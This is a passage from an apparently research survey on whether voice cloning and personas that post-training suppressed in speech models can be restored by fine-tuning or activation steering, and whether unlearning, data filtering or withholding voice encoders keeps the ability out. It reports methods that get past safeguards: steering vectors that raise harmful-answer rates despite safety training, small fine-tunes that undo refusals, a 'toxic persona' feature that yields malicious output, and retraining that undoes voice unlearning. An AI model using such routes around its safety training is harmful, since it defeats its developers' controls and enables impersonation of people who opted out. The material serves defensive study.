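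Only the last training stage, which used 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation, had the same voice in Moshi's stream every time. Kyutai describes no examples of Moshi declining a user's request to imitate someone, and no penalty for using other voices. Consistent examples alone were enough to produce the 98.7% score in Kyutai's voice test.

Moshi predicts both sides of a conversation, the user's audio as well as its own. In normal use, the program discards the prediction for the user and substitutes the real audio, but in training, errors on either side change the weights. The user's voice changed from one conversation to the next, so the last stage trained Moshi to use one voice in its own stream while also training it further to predict many different voices in the user's.

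This makes it unlikely that the last stage erased Moshi's ability to continue a stranger's voice. The ability might not transfer automatically from one stream to the other, because the small network that chooses the final audio tokens has separate weights for each stream. But the much larger network that feeds it is shared. Kuzmin and colleagues were able to read the user's voice from Moshi's layers, which also suggests that the ability survived.

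Roy and colleagues started from this fully trained model. According to the model card, they used Moshiko, the version with a synthetic male voice. Kyutai trained Moshi with an actor's voice and with a synthetic one but does not specify which version scored 98.7%, so Moshiko's score could be slightly different.

### Restored or newly learned

PersonaPlex therefore did begin with a model whose voice training had worked. The scores alone can't show whether the new training uncovered an old ability or taught a new one. A simpler possibility is that Moshi could copy voices all along, but users had no way to request it.

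Moshi's similarity score of 0.10 compares its fixed voice with sample recordings it was never told to imitate, so the score is not evidence of how well it could imitate them. A more useful test would give the original Moshi, with no further training, the same recording in the same place as PersonaPlex. If Moshi then scored 0.4, most of the apparent recovery would be due to the new input. If it stayed near 0.10, the last stage of Moshi's training would have suppressed the behavior. Roy and colleagues do not report this test.

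In their blog post *NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues lean toward the view that the ability was already there. They write that fine-tuning "appears to retain" Moshi's conversational skills while letting users guide them with a prompt. But they mainly discuss conversation in general and offer no separate evidence about voices.

Better evidence comes from another Kyutai model, a text-to-speech system built to produce the synthetic conversations for Moshi's last training stage. It shares Moshi's audio pre-training and takes its voice from a recording placed before the text. Its final fine-tuning used only 170 hours of conversation. Kyutai gives no speaker-similarity score for it, but it was good enough to voice more than 20,000 hours of training data. The pre-trained network that Moshi was built from could evidently become a voice cloner with little additional data.

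However, a network with no previous skill at copying voices might have learned a good deal about it from Nvidia's training data. The data drew on about 23,700 sample recordings, and in many conversations the model had to speak in the voice it had just been given.

The quality of the copies also seems to have depended on the quality of the examples. For the released version, Nvidia switched to a single text-to-speech program that kept each voice more consistent, and Roy and colleagues credit this change for the rise in similarity from 0.57 to 0.65. If fine-tuning only activated an ability the model already had, we might expect the examples to matter less. However, inconsistent examples could also have suppressed that ability by training the model to let its voice drift.

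PersonaPlex probably recovered most of its ability to copy voices from Moshi and learned the rest. The main evidence is Moshi's training history, in which the model predicted many voices from beginning to end. A quarter of the data was also nearly enough, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows how much data a comparable model without that history would need.

Moshi's ability to adopt personas was never suppressed as tightly as its voice cloning. The conversations in its last training stage included requests to talk angrily or like a pirate, and scenes with characters such as detectives and superheroes. Kyutai lists roleplay among the model's intended uses. Nvidia added a way for the operator to set a role in advance and made the model keep to it.

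Roy and colleagues asked PersonaPlex to play an astronaut whose reactor is melting down, a role far from anything in the new training data. The model talks about the emergency with suitable urgency and technical vocabulary. They suspect this is "a leftover" from the text on which Kyutai trained Moshi's underlying language model. That is plausible, since customer service calls contain little about reactors, but the example is one clip that Nvidia chose. The clip also doesn't show whether the model recovered a persona or used general knowledge in a new role.

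### How much speech one new voice takes

Imitating one particular person would only require replacing the model's fixed voice with that person's, not giving it the ability to copy anyone. Kyutai (2025) announced in April, about seven months after releasing Moshi, that users could change the model's voice, tone and personality by training it on their own data. Its example used only 20 hours of recorded dialogue, which shows that a small dataset can change the voice. The announcement includes no similarity score, so we can't tell how close the copy was.

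Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*, offer measurements from a small text-to-speech model. They fine-tuned it separately on six audiobook readers, with between 3.5 and 18.5 hours of speech from each. The model's output became more similar to the reader's voice in all six cases. Sound quality, which they scored automatically on a scale of 1 to 5, was less predictable:

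| Reader | Hours of speech | Change in sound quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 3.9 | +0.42 |
| 11614 | 3.9 | +0.14 |
| 1259 | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| 1401 | 17.6 | −0.27 |
| 1212 | 18.5 | −0.41 |

The readers with the most data had the worst results. Purwar and Choudhary blame a lack of variety in those recordings, which they say led the model to copy their noise and flaws along with the voice. This may be right, but the three larger datasets also came from a different collection, with clips about five times as long, so there could be other causes. The training loss kept improving while the sound got worse, so relying on it to judge a copied voice could be misleading.

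The model could already imitate a sample recording before fine-tuning, so it is a poor stand-in for a model with a suppressed voice. The experiments used at least 3.5 hours, so the minimum could be far lower. The paper cites earlier work by Bondaruk and Kubiak (2025) that adapted a text-to-speech model to a speaker from a single noisy recording.

If replacing a voice does take hours of speech, the people most at risk are those with many public recordings, such as podcasters and politicians. A model that copies voices on request needs only a few seconds of speech, so it can copy almost anyone. PersonaPlex restored this more general ability by training on thousands of hours of synthetic speech, which included no recordings of the people whose voices would later be copied.

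### An experiment to tell the two apart

To find out whether fine-tuning restores an ability or teaches it, researchers could give identical fine-tuning to three models:

- the suppressed model, with its fixed voice
- its base model, from just before the fixed-voice training
- a novice, which has the same design and a similar amount of training but has never heard more than a few voices

Each would train on increasing amounts of data, perhaps from one hour up to a thousand, with several random seeds for each amount. The researchers would then measure how well each model copied strangers' voices and note how many hours it needed to reach some fixed similarity, such as 0.5. If H stands for those hours, the share of the learning that survived suppression is

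retained share = (H_novice − H_suppressed) / (H_novice − H_base)

Suppose the base model needs 10 hours of fine-tuning data, mostly to adapt to the new format, while the suppressed model needs 40 and the novice needs 400. The retained share is then (400 − 40) / (400 − 10) ≈ 0.92, and we could say that fine-tuning mostly restored an old ability. If the suppressed model needed 380 hours, the share would be about 0.05, and the model would have relearned the ability almost entirely. Unlike R, this measure accounts for the amount of data.

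The experiment should include the base model because even a model with nothing suppressed may need some training on sample recordings and role descriptions. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake time spent learning the format for time spent recovering suppressed behavior.

The novice is the hardest model to build. Training it on recordings of only a few people would also limit its exposure to accents, topics and styles of conversation, and it might copy voices badly just because it handled speech badly. One solution is to convert all the pre-training recordings to the same few voices while keeping the words and timing. With a design like Moshi's, this would have to include the user's side of the conversation, or the novice would learn other voices from it. Converting 7 million hours would be very expensive, but a smaller set of models would be enough to test the principle.

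A cheaper experiment would vary the number of voices in the fine-tuning data and keep the hours constant. If a suppressed model fine-tuned on only ten people's voices could then copy thousands of other voices, it must have learned how human voices vary before fine-tuning, since ten examples could hardly have taught it that. PersonaPlex can't be used to settle the question because its training drew on so many recordings, but Nvidia or anyone else with a similar dataset could repeat the training with fewer voices.

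The same design would work for personas, with characters in place of voices. Graders would need to give separate scores for how well a model stays in character and whether its answers are correct, since PersonaPlex improved at both.

### Models released in pairs

Outside researchers need access to both a suppressed model and its base model to run such experiments. They can't run them on Moshi because Kyutai released two versions, each with its own fixed voice, but none from before the last stage of training.

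The closest match is a family of text-to-speech models from Alibaba. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) lists four pairs, covering two model sizes and two codecs. In each pair, Base can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and CustomVoice speaks in preset voices, with no cloning among its listed features. The preset voices come from what the Qwen team calls "lightweight speaker fine-tuning" of the base model. Researchers could compare the four pairs to check whether a result depends on model size or codec.

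These models have some drawbacks for this purpose. The Qwen team reports two rounds of training on preferences and rewards before the speaker fine-tuning, so the Base version may not be a base model in the strict sense. The team also gives no cloning scores for CustomVoice. CustomVoice may lack cloning because fine-tuning suppressed it, because the developers left out a component it needs, or only because they don't support it. Researchers would need to know which before interpreting any recovery. These models also only read text aloud, so they don't have the main difficulty of a conversational model, which is to keep its own voice while processing someone else's.

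Xiaomi has published a base and an instruction-trained version of MiMo-Audio, which can hold conversations. But its post-training used many voices, so studying it would not show what happens to a model after its developer has restricted it to one. The pair would be more useful for studying personas, because the base version continues as whatever character it hears, while the other has learned to follow instructions.

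Kyutai could fill the largest gap without releasing the model. If it still has the version of Moshi from just before the last training stage, it could give that version the sample recordings from Nvidia's test and publish the speaker similarity. That figure would replace the makeshift reference in the calculation of R. Running the same test on Moshiko would show how much of the 0.10 was due to suppression and how much to the lack of any way to request a voice.

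## Whether steering can bring back a suppressed voice or persona

If a model starts copying voices after fine-tuning, it is hard to rule out that the fine-tuning taught it to. Steering largely avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights. If a small, fixed change to the activations made a model with one preset voice start copying strangers' voices, the ability to copy them must still have been in its weights.

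No published study appears to have used steering to restore voice cloning in a speech model after post-training suppressed it. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have so far proposed few steering methods for speech. Researchers have steered voices in models built for cloning, emotion in Moshi, refusals in audio models and personas in text models, and these experiments give some idea of what a direct test might find.

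### The steering formula

Let h be the list of activations at one layer for one token or audio frame. Steering replaces it with

h' = h + a·v

where v is the direction of the change and a is its strength. The usual way to find v is to run the model under two conditions and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average h under condition 1) − (average h under condition 2)

Suppose h had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on sad recordings and (1, 1) on neutral ones. Then v would be (2, 0), and steering towards sadness would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets of recordings have in common, leaving the difference in emotion and anything else that differs between them. The refusal direction in text models is also a difference between two averages.

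The vector v is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, one for each activation in a layer of Moshi, while the whole model has billions of weights. A list that short can hardly contain everything needed to say any sentence sadly, so a successful nudge must be triggering something the weights can already do.

Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check on this reasoning in *SALSA*, using Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes speech as input and answers in text. They trained the steering vectors on transcribed recordings instead of subtracting averages, and kept the model's own weights fixed. With 200 recordings per language, the word error rate fell from 87.5% to 28.3% in Russian, but only from 108.4% to 87.5% in Twi, a language spoken mainly in Ghana. (The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain extra words.) Pre-training had included Russian for both main parts of the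 model and Twi for neither. We would expect this result if steering mostly draws on abilities a model already has, though two languages are a small sample.

### Reading a voice and producing it

When Kuzmin and colleagues probed Moshi, they could identify the user's voice at least as easily from the last layer as from the first, so the information is still there when the main network passes its output to the part that generates audio. In the version of SALM-Duplex with a codec-style encoder, however, speaker information gradually faded, and the probe's error rate rose from 7.5% in the first layer to 20.1% in the last.

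That does not mean the information can control the voice Moshi speaks in. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, tested the difference in VoxCPM2, a text-to-speech model that copies the voice in a sample recording. They gave it a recording of one speaker, A, and tried to make it sound like another, B, by adding the difference between the activations for the two speakers' recordings. They did this for 60 pairings of 30 speakers:

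| Where they made the change | Accuracy of a speaker probe | Gain in similarity to B | Pairs that ended up closer to B than to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 94.7% | +0.326 | 60 of 60 |
| Middle layer | 96.3% | +0.227 | 52 of 60 |
| Last layer | 97.0% | 0.000 | 0 of 60 |

The probe performed best after the last layer, where steering had no effect. At that point, the part of the model that produces sound uses only the final position in the sequence, so changes to the positions that hold the recording never reach it. A probe on Moshi could likewise pick up information that has no effect on Moshi's own voice.

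The first-layer result is the best evidence so far that steering can produce a chosen voice. Human listeners heard the change too, and the words stayed as clear as before. From the averages that Zheng and colleagues report, the unsteered speech scored about 0.640 against A and 0.141 against B, and steering raised the score against B to 0.467. If VoxCPM2 would also score 0.640 when given B's recording in the normal way, steering closed

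(0.467 − 0.141) / (0.640 − 0.141) ≈ 0.65

of the gap.

This success is limited evidence that steering can bring back a suppressed voice. Adding the difference between B's and A's activations to A's activations gives B's activations, so at the strength used in the main test, steering was much like giving the model B's recording, and the vector itself contained the voice. VoxCPM2 is also designed to clone voices, so steering did not have to restore a suppressed ability.

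In a second cloning model, dots.tts, steering the main network never brought the speech closer to B than to A. It weakened A's voice and garbled many of the words. This model also sends a numerical summary of the speaker's voice directly to the part that generates sound, which the researchers left unchanged. When they switched off the summary, similarity to A fell from 0.849 to 0.006. In a model with this design, it may be impossible to produce a particular voice by changing only the main network.

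### Steering away from a voice

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, used steering for protection. Their method, TruS, is meant to stop a cloning model from imitating people who have asked not to be copied. It takes the activations for one such person's recording and subtracts the average for 30 other speakers. With the resulting direction scaled to length 1 and written v̂, TruS changes the activations to

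h' = h − a (h · v̂) v̂

The product h · v̂ measures how far the activations already point towards that person's voice. Subtracting the component along v̂ leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged, which ideally includes the words and the emotion.

On a model called F5-TTS, TruS lowered speaker similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for people in the model's training data. It also worked for people outside the training data, lowering their score from 0.668 to 0.488. In a separate test on acted emotional speech, TruS left the emotion almost intact.

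TruS weakened the resemblance but did not erase it. A version of the same model retrained to forget the same people scored 0.106, apparently because it gave almost everyone a random voice. If 0.106 is roughly the score for an unrelated voice, TruS removed only about a third of the resemblance.

Steering away from a voice is also easier than steering towards one, since far more changes make speech sound less like a given person than more like them. In VoxCPM2, Zheng and colleagues found that changes of the same size in directions unrelated to B lowered the similarity to A by 0.195 but brought the speech no closer to B.

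Steering can change a voice even when it targets something else. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) reports that steering a cloning model to neutralize a speaker's accent lowered speaker similarity from 0.84 to 0.76, although the speaker-recognition model may simply have been sensitive to accent. If steering made a model's output less similar to a preset voice, that would therefore be weak evidence that it had restored cloning.

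### Emotion in Moshi's speech

Moshi is closer to the models in question, because its developers trained it to converse in a single voice. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, tried to steer its emotion. Kuli placed recordings by ten speakers in the stream that normally carries Moshi's own speech, and subtracted the average activations for neutral recordings from the average for each emotion. Moshi then spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences with each direction added, and a classifier scored the results from 0 to 1:

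| Emotion | Without steering | With steering | Real recordings | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.035 | 0.650 | 0.448 | 149% |
| Happiness | 0.163 | 0.481 | 0.633 | 68% |
| Surprise | 0.004 | 0.136 | 0.458 | 29% |
| Anger | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.717 | 25% |

The last column uses the formula for the recovered share, with real recordings as the reference. Speech steered toward sadness scored higher than real sad speech. Speech steered toward anger and surprise mostly came out as happy, with happiness scores of 0.328 and 0.463, respectively. Random directions of the same size barely changed the scores, so the effects came from the particular directions used for steering.

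The vectors explain much of the drift. Kuli computed each direction twice, using different speakers. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between anger and surprise, so subtracting averages hardly separates those two emotions. Sadness stands well apart from the others. The information needed to distinguish anger, happiness and surprise was still present, since a probe could tell them apart about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for guessing.

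Removing half of what the emotion directions had in common raised anger from 26% to 40% of its score in real speech, but removing all of it left almost no anger. The results also partly reflect Moshi's own limits, since it preserved only 40% of the anger score when it reproduced real angry recordings. Measured against that limit, steering reached 56% for anger.

The steered speech was often hard to understand. The word error rate rose from 24.3% without steering to 51.4% when steering toward sadness and 71.5% toward surprise. The unsteered rate was already high partly because Kuli used a compressed version of the model. Sadness was also weaker when Moshi chose its own words, scoring only 0.313. All the emotion scores come from one classifier, with no human listeners.

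The experiment shows that a fixed vector can change how Moshi sounds, but emotion was never suppressed in Moshi. Its final training stage included many speaking styles, so the sadness may come from post-training rather than the base model. If subtracting averages can't separate anger from surprise, it seems unlikely to pick out one stranger's voice from thousands, though it might still control the simpler choice between the preset voice and the user's.

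One part of the study nearly tested for suppressed voice copying. Kuli placed a recording in Moshi's own stream, then let Moshi continue without steering. About 85% of the continuations had too little speech to score, and Kuli scored the rest only for emotion. Speaker similarity scores for the same clips would have shown whether Moshi continued in the recorded speaker's voice or returned to its own.

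### Refusals in audio models

Steering can make audio models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. The clearest figures come from an attempt to do the opposite. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, wanted to make audio models refuse more, and first tried two directions computed from spoken requests. They then computed a third by comparing the same harmful recordings with and without a written refusal added. These are the harmful-answer rates on one set of spoken requests:

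| Steering | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 15.6% |
| From speech: safe minus harmful requests | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| From speech: refused minus answered requests | 90.8% | 30.7% |
| From added text (SARSteer) | 10.8% | 10.0% |

SARSteer also removes the part of its direction that overlaps with harmless requests, so that the model does not start refusing them. It worked on both models.

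Lin and colleagues' first speech direction doesn't support their conclusion that speech activations are unsuitable for safety steering. They reach that conclusion because harmful and safe recordings stay far apart at every layer. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and adding it caused refusals. Lin and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, so adding their vector should reduce refusals, and it did.

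The second direction did fail, since it should have increased refusals and didn't. The requests a model refuses may differ in topic or wording from those it answers, and the average difference would reflect those differences too. Foo and Lee's experiments also count against a general rule about speech, because directions from spoken and typed requests had almost the same effect in Qwen2.5-Omni.

Steering with a fixed vector sharply raised the harmful-answer rate in both models without changing their weights, so the ability to give those answers had survived safety training. Lin and colleagues did not test the base models, so their results can't show what share of the original behavior the vector recovered.

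### Personas in text models

The best evidence that steering can bring back suppressed characters comes from text models. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Researchers find a vector by having a model answer questions with the trait and with its opposite, then taking the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

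Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of these directions in OLMo-3, a text model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. They found usable directions after 0.22% of pre-training. Directions from early in pre-training could still steer the finished assistant after several rounds of post-training. The traits became harder to bring out mainly after preference training, but the early directions kept working.

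This is close to the experiment speech models need, because it took vectors from the model before post-training and tested them on the model afterwards. The result was less clear for a second model, Apertus, where directions for the "evil" trait had almost no effect on the post-trained model unless they came from late in pre-training. In one set of tests on OLMo-3, the "evil" direction also had only a modest effect, raising the trait's score by about 13 points out of 100.

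In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters instead of single traits. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and compared the activations with those of the ordinary assistant. Steering a model away from the assistant made it more likely to claim to be someone else, and steering it further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona. In the one base model they examined, the main differences between characters were nearly the same as in its post-trained version. However, they measured the base model on text the post-trained version had written, which may have made the two look more alike.

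In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used data from GPT-4o's pre-training to break the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, one of which corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made the ordinary GPT-4o express malicious intent or encourage illegal and unethical acts. Weakening it suppressed such answers in versions of the model that had begun giving them after being fine-tuned on bad advice.

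Steering changes some traits more than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open-weight models. Steering had the largest effects on traits that the models rarely showed, such as exaggeration and sycophancy, and little effect on traits they already showed strongly. It could also bring out a harmful trait that one of the models normally refused to display, though the model sometimes went back to refusing partway through its reasoning. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did, so some of the changes could come from disturbing the model in general. Earlier studies cited in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that steering can also work well on some prompts and poorly on others.

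No published work seems to have tested whether steering restores a suppressed character in a speech model. Many speech models start from a trained text model, and in at least some of them, refusal directions carry over from text to speech. Persona directions may carry over too, though they would probably affect the words more reliably than the delivery. Judging by Kuli's results, a model steered to play an angry character could say furious words in a cheerful voice.

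### What a direct test would need to measure

A vector computed from one person's recordings can carry that person's voice into the model, as in VoxCPM2. To show that the ability to copy voices had survived in the weights, researchers would have to use the same vector for every speaker and test it on people whose recordings weren't used to make it. The vector would contain nothing about these new speakers, so if the model still copied their voices, it must have taken each voice from the input audio and reproduced it using its own weights.

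The score should separate copying from a mere change of voice. Let y_i be the model's speech after it hears speaker i, and let s_i be a different recording of the same speaker. A suitable measure is

C = average over i of [similarity(y_i, s_i) − average over j ≠ i of similarity(y_i, s_j)]

C is the steered speech's score against the right speaker minus its score against the others. If those scores were 0.50 and 0.10, C would be 0.40. If steering only moved the model from its preset voice to some other fixed voice, the two scores would be about equal and C would be close to zero. Calculating C for the base model and the unsteered release as well would give the share that steering recovered.

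The test would also need random vectors of the same size for comparison, and a second speaker-recognition model or human listeners to confirm the scores. Word error rates would show whether the speech was still intelligible. The test would also need to measure how long the copied voice lasted, since a model might produce it for a second and then return to its preset voice. But researchers would have little need for the expensive novice model that a fine-tuning experiment requires, because one fixed vector can teach a model little about how voices differ.

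If steering restored the model's ability to copy voices, that would be strong evidence that post-training had hidden the ability without removing it. A failure would be much weaker evidence that the ability was gone, because it might depend on a different direction, on several directions, or on a part of the network the researchers didn't steer. In that case, how quickly the model learned to copy voices through fine-tuning would be a better guide to how much of the ability was left.

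## Whether the ability can be kept out of a released model

Moshi speaks in one voice, but Nvidia used six hours of fine-tuning to turn it into a model that copies almost any voice. Developers who want to publish weights without that risk can try to keep the ability out in three main ways. They can train a finished model to forget certain people's voices, which is called unlearning. They can leave data out of pre-training so that the model never learns to copy voices. Or they can publish the model without its voice encoder, so that users have no ready way to give it a new voice.

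### Forgetting ten voices

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a voice-cloning model's ability to copy ten people while keeping its ability to copy everyone else. They used their own version of Voicebox, a text-to-speech design from Meta that fills in missing stretches of speech from the text and the surrounding audio. They trained it on 50,000 hours of audiobooks with about 7,000 readers and chose the ten at random from those readers.

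Voicebox builds speech out of random noise. If it has a sample of someone's voice, it matches the sample. If it has none, the noise determines the voice, which therefore changes from one attempt to the next. The unlearning method makes use of this:

1. A frozen copy of the original model reads a sentence with no voice sample, so the voice is random.
2. The model in training gets the same sentence together with a forgotten speaker's sample.
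3. Training pushes its output towards the random voice from step 1.

For all other speakers, training continues as before, with their real speech as the target. The full objective is to minimize

λ × (error on other speakers) + (1 − λ) × (error on forgotten speakers, measured against the random voice)

where λ sets how much the other speakers count.

The replacement voice has to vary because someone could reverse a fixed disguise. If the model always raised a forgotten speaker's pitch by the same amount, anyone could lower it again. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced a score for randomness. For each test sentence i, they took the voice embedding a_i of the new model's speech, given the forgotten speaker's sample, and the embedding b_i of the original model's speech with no sample. They converted both embeddings to probabilities and calculated

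randomness = 1 − average over i of JSD(a_i, b_i)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that gives the same result whichever distribution comes first. A score near 1 is meant to show that the sample has no effect on the model's output and that the voices vary as much as they would without it.

The score for the forgotten speakers rose from 0.846 to 0.871, a small rise given how well the original model copied these people. The score also compares each output with one random voice, not with the other outputs, so a model that always answered in the same average voice might score well too. A plot of the embeddings is better evidence of variety. It shows the outputs for the forgotten speakers mixed together rather than clustered by person.

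Speaker similarity gives a clearer picture of what the method achieved:

| Version of the model | Similarity to forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word error rate, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Trained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Trained further on everyone else | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% |
| Trained to differ from the original on the ten | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
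| Trained towards random voices | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Real recordings of two different people scored 0.09 on average in the same test, and the middle half of such pairs fell between 0.02 and 0.17. The final score of 0.169 is therefore at the upper end of the normal range for two different people. Listeners' ratings of the model's resemblance to the forgotten speakers also fell, from 4.44 before unlearning to 1.28 after it on a scale of 1 to 5. The version trained only to differ from the original also had a low similarity score, but largely because it produced noise.

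The remaining speakers' similarity score fell slightly, from 0.649 to 0.631. That is a drop of 2.8%, though Kim and colleagues give 2.6% in their conclusion. People who happened to sound like one of the ten lost no more than others. The method worked about as well for one or three speakers as for ten. It also worked for a person whose voice was not in the training data, lowering that person's score from 0.678 to 0.186.

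The same unlearning method did much worse on a different model, F5-TTS, when tested by Lee and colleagues, who proposed the steering method TruS as an alternative that needs less compute. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.510 (22%) for the speakers meant to be forgotten and from 0.678 to 0.549 (19%) for everyone else, so the training weakened cloning almost equally for both groups. It also took 430 hours on two graphics processors. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and an approach developed on one model may need adjusting for another. Even so, a developer can't assume that the 2.8% will carry over.

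### What forgetting amounts to

Even when the method works perfectly, it protects only the people on the list. Everyone else's voice remains as easy to copy as before, which Kim and colleagues intended because they wanted to keep the model useful. To be protected, people have to know that the model exists, ask its developer to remove their voices from it, and hand over recordings of themselves. Each new batch of requests requires more training.

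"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word. To answer ten people's samples with random voices and copy everyone else's faithfully, the model has to tell the ten apart from the rest. When Kim and colleagues used samples from other people whose voices closely resembled a forgotten speaker's, the model still copied them with a similarity of 0.622, compared with 0.637 before. So the model can still produce voices very like the forgotten ones, and it has learned to recognize the people it should not copy. That looks more like a refusal than a loss of ability.

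Kim and colleagues tested how well the unlearning would hold by training the finished model on more speech from the ten forgotten speakers. The last column gives the recovered share for those speakers, with the original model as the reference:

| Speech per forgotten speaker | Similarity to forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | 0.631 | 0 |
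| About 1 minute | 0.162 | 0.226 | −0.01 |
| About 15 minutes | 0.735 | 0.303 | 1.05 |

With 15 minutes of audio from each person, less than one podcast episode, the model copied the forgotten voices slightly more closely than before the unlearning, but it lost most of its ability to copy anyone else. Kim and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't restore the original model this way and has only built a text-to-speech program for ten particular people, which other software could provide as well. This is a reasonable description of the model, but it doesn't help the ten people, whose voices the model can copy again.

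The result for one minute is more encouraging, and Kim and colleagues argue that it covers the practical case of a fraudster with a short clip. But the one-minute run was less than half as long as the other, so the two runs differed in more than the amount of speech. It also tested only one way of attacking the model. And a fraudster with a minute of speech would have little reason to attack this model, because an ordinary cloning program needs far less.

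Unlearning is more promising on a hosted service, where customers can't retrain the model, but a simpler safeguard is also available there. The company could compare each uploaded sample with a list of people who have opted out and decline any match, without affecting other speakers. Kim and colleagues object that filtering is often insufficient, because an attacker may recover a person's traits from data that looks anonymous. This objection applies more to disguising a voice than to refusing to produce it.

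### Leaving voices out of pre-training

Deleting people's recordings from the training data did little to stop a model from copying their voices. Kim and colleagues trained a model from scratch without the ten speakers, and it scored 0.687 for similarity, compared with 0.708 for the model trained on their recordings (second row of the similarity table). The network had learned from thousands of other readers how voices vary, and it needed only a short sample to copy a new one.

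Filtering has worked far better in text models, where developers have used it to keep out knowledge of a subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered material on biological threats out of the pre-training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. According to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. By contrast, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those examples only had to uncover what the model already knew, while fine-tuning a filtered model has to supply the missing knowledge.

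*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) later took the same side, citing studies of unlearning to support the view that an ability already present in a base model is "extremely hard to remove". It also notes that discarding whole documents loses harmless text, since many of them are harmless apart from a few passages. Filtering individual tokens would save the rest.

None of this proves that filtering is permanent. Ten thousand steps is a long attack, but it is still an attack of fixed length, and the six text-model defenses that Zloczower and colleagues tested all weakened as fine-tuning went on. Voices also differ from biology in ways that make filtering harder:

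- Text about biological threats is a small part of the data. Almost every recording teaches a speech model something about voices.
- Someone who wants to put back dangerous knowledge needs specialist text. Someone who wants to teach a model to copy voices can use free, lawful collections of recordings by hundreds or thousands of people.
- A filtered text model lacks facts. A cloning model gets the facts about a voice from the sample, so what a developer must keep out is a general skill.

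Removing particular voices is therefore not enough. A developer would have to limit the model to very few voices, and it is unclear whether such a model could still speak well.

Developers could very probably keep the ability to imitate a stranger's voice out of a model that only reads text aloud. For years, text-to-speech programs learned from one actor's recordings. Many of them were clear and pleasant to listen to, and they had no means of imitating a stranger. Reading aloud is a narrow task, however, and a conversational model needs far more speech than any one actor could provide. Kyutai pre-trained Moshi on 7 million hours of audio. One person recording for eight hours every day would need about 2,400 years to record that much.

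The developer would have to make most of the data artificially, either by converting existing recordings to a few voices or by synthesizing new speech, as Kyutai did for Moshi's final stage. Doing this for all of pre-training would be expensive, and any flaw in the artificial voices would end up in the model. The model would probably also lose some laughter, hesitation and emotion, since conversion software tends to smooth these out.

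A conversational model must also understand people with every kind of voice and accent, so its training audio can't be limited to a few voices. Token-level filtering suggests that the model could take in speech from many people while learning to predict only the speech of approved voices. Moshi was also trained to predict the user's speech. A similar model trained without that task would still practice understanding strangers, but it would get no practice in speaking like them.

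The choice of audio tokens could help too. In the AudioLM experiment, phonetic tokens preserved most of the words but not the speaker's voice. If a language model handled only such tokens, and a separate decoder trained on one actor turned them into sound, neither part would have much ability to copy a stranger's voice. Phonetic tokens carry rhythm and intonation, so the model need not sound flat, though it would miss other information in the user's voice.

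No published work appears to have built a large conversational model this way and then tried to teach it cloning. Nvidia's training data for PersonaPlex would make a good test. If a model that had produced only a few voices learned to copy new ones from the same 560 hours that were nearly enough for Moshi, limiting its pre-training would have achieved very little. If it needed ten times as much data, filtering would have made misuse considerably harder, and a developer could weigh that benefit against the loss of quality.

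Another way to produce the same kind of model may take fewer resources. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions a finding from text that a new model trained to imitate an unlearned one can perform as well as a model trained only on harmless data. The speech equivalent would be to generate a great deal of conversation with a model that keeps to its preset voice, then train a new network from scratch on only that conversation. The new network would learn from the old one's outputs without receiving the weights in which the old one's other abilities might survive. It is unknown whether the new network would talk as well as the old one.

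### Releases without a voice encoder

Three developers have tried the remaining approach, which requires no new training. They published text-to-speech models that can speak in a supplied set of voices but withheld the part that processes new recordings.

| Model | Stated reason | Way to get another voice | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS (July 2025) | Consent and preventing abuse | Donate a voice to the public collection | CC BY 4.0 |
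| ByteDance's MegaTTS 3 | "Security issues" | Submit a clip for checking | Apache 2.0 |
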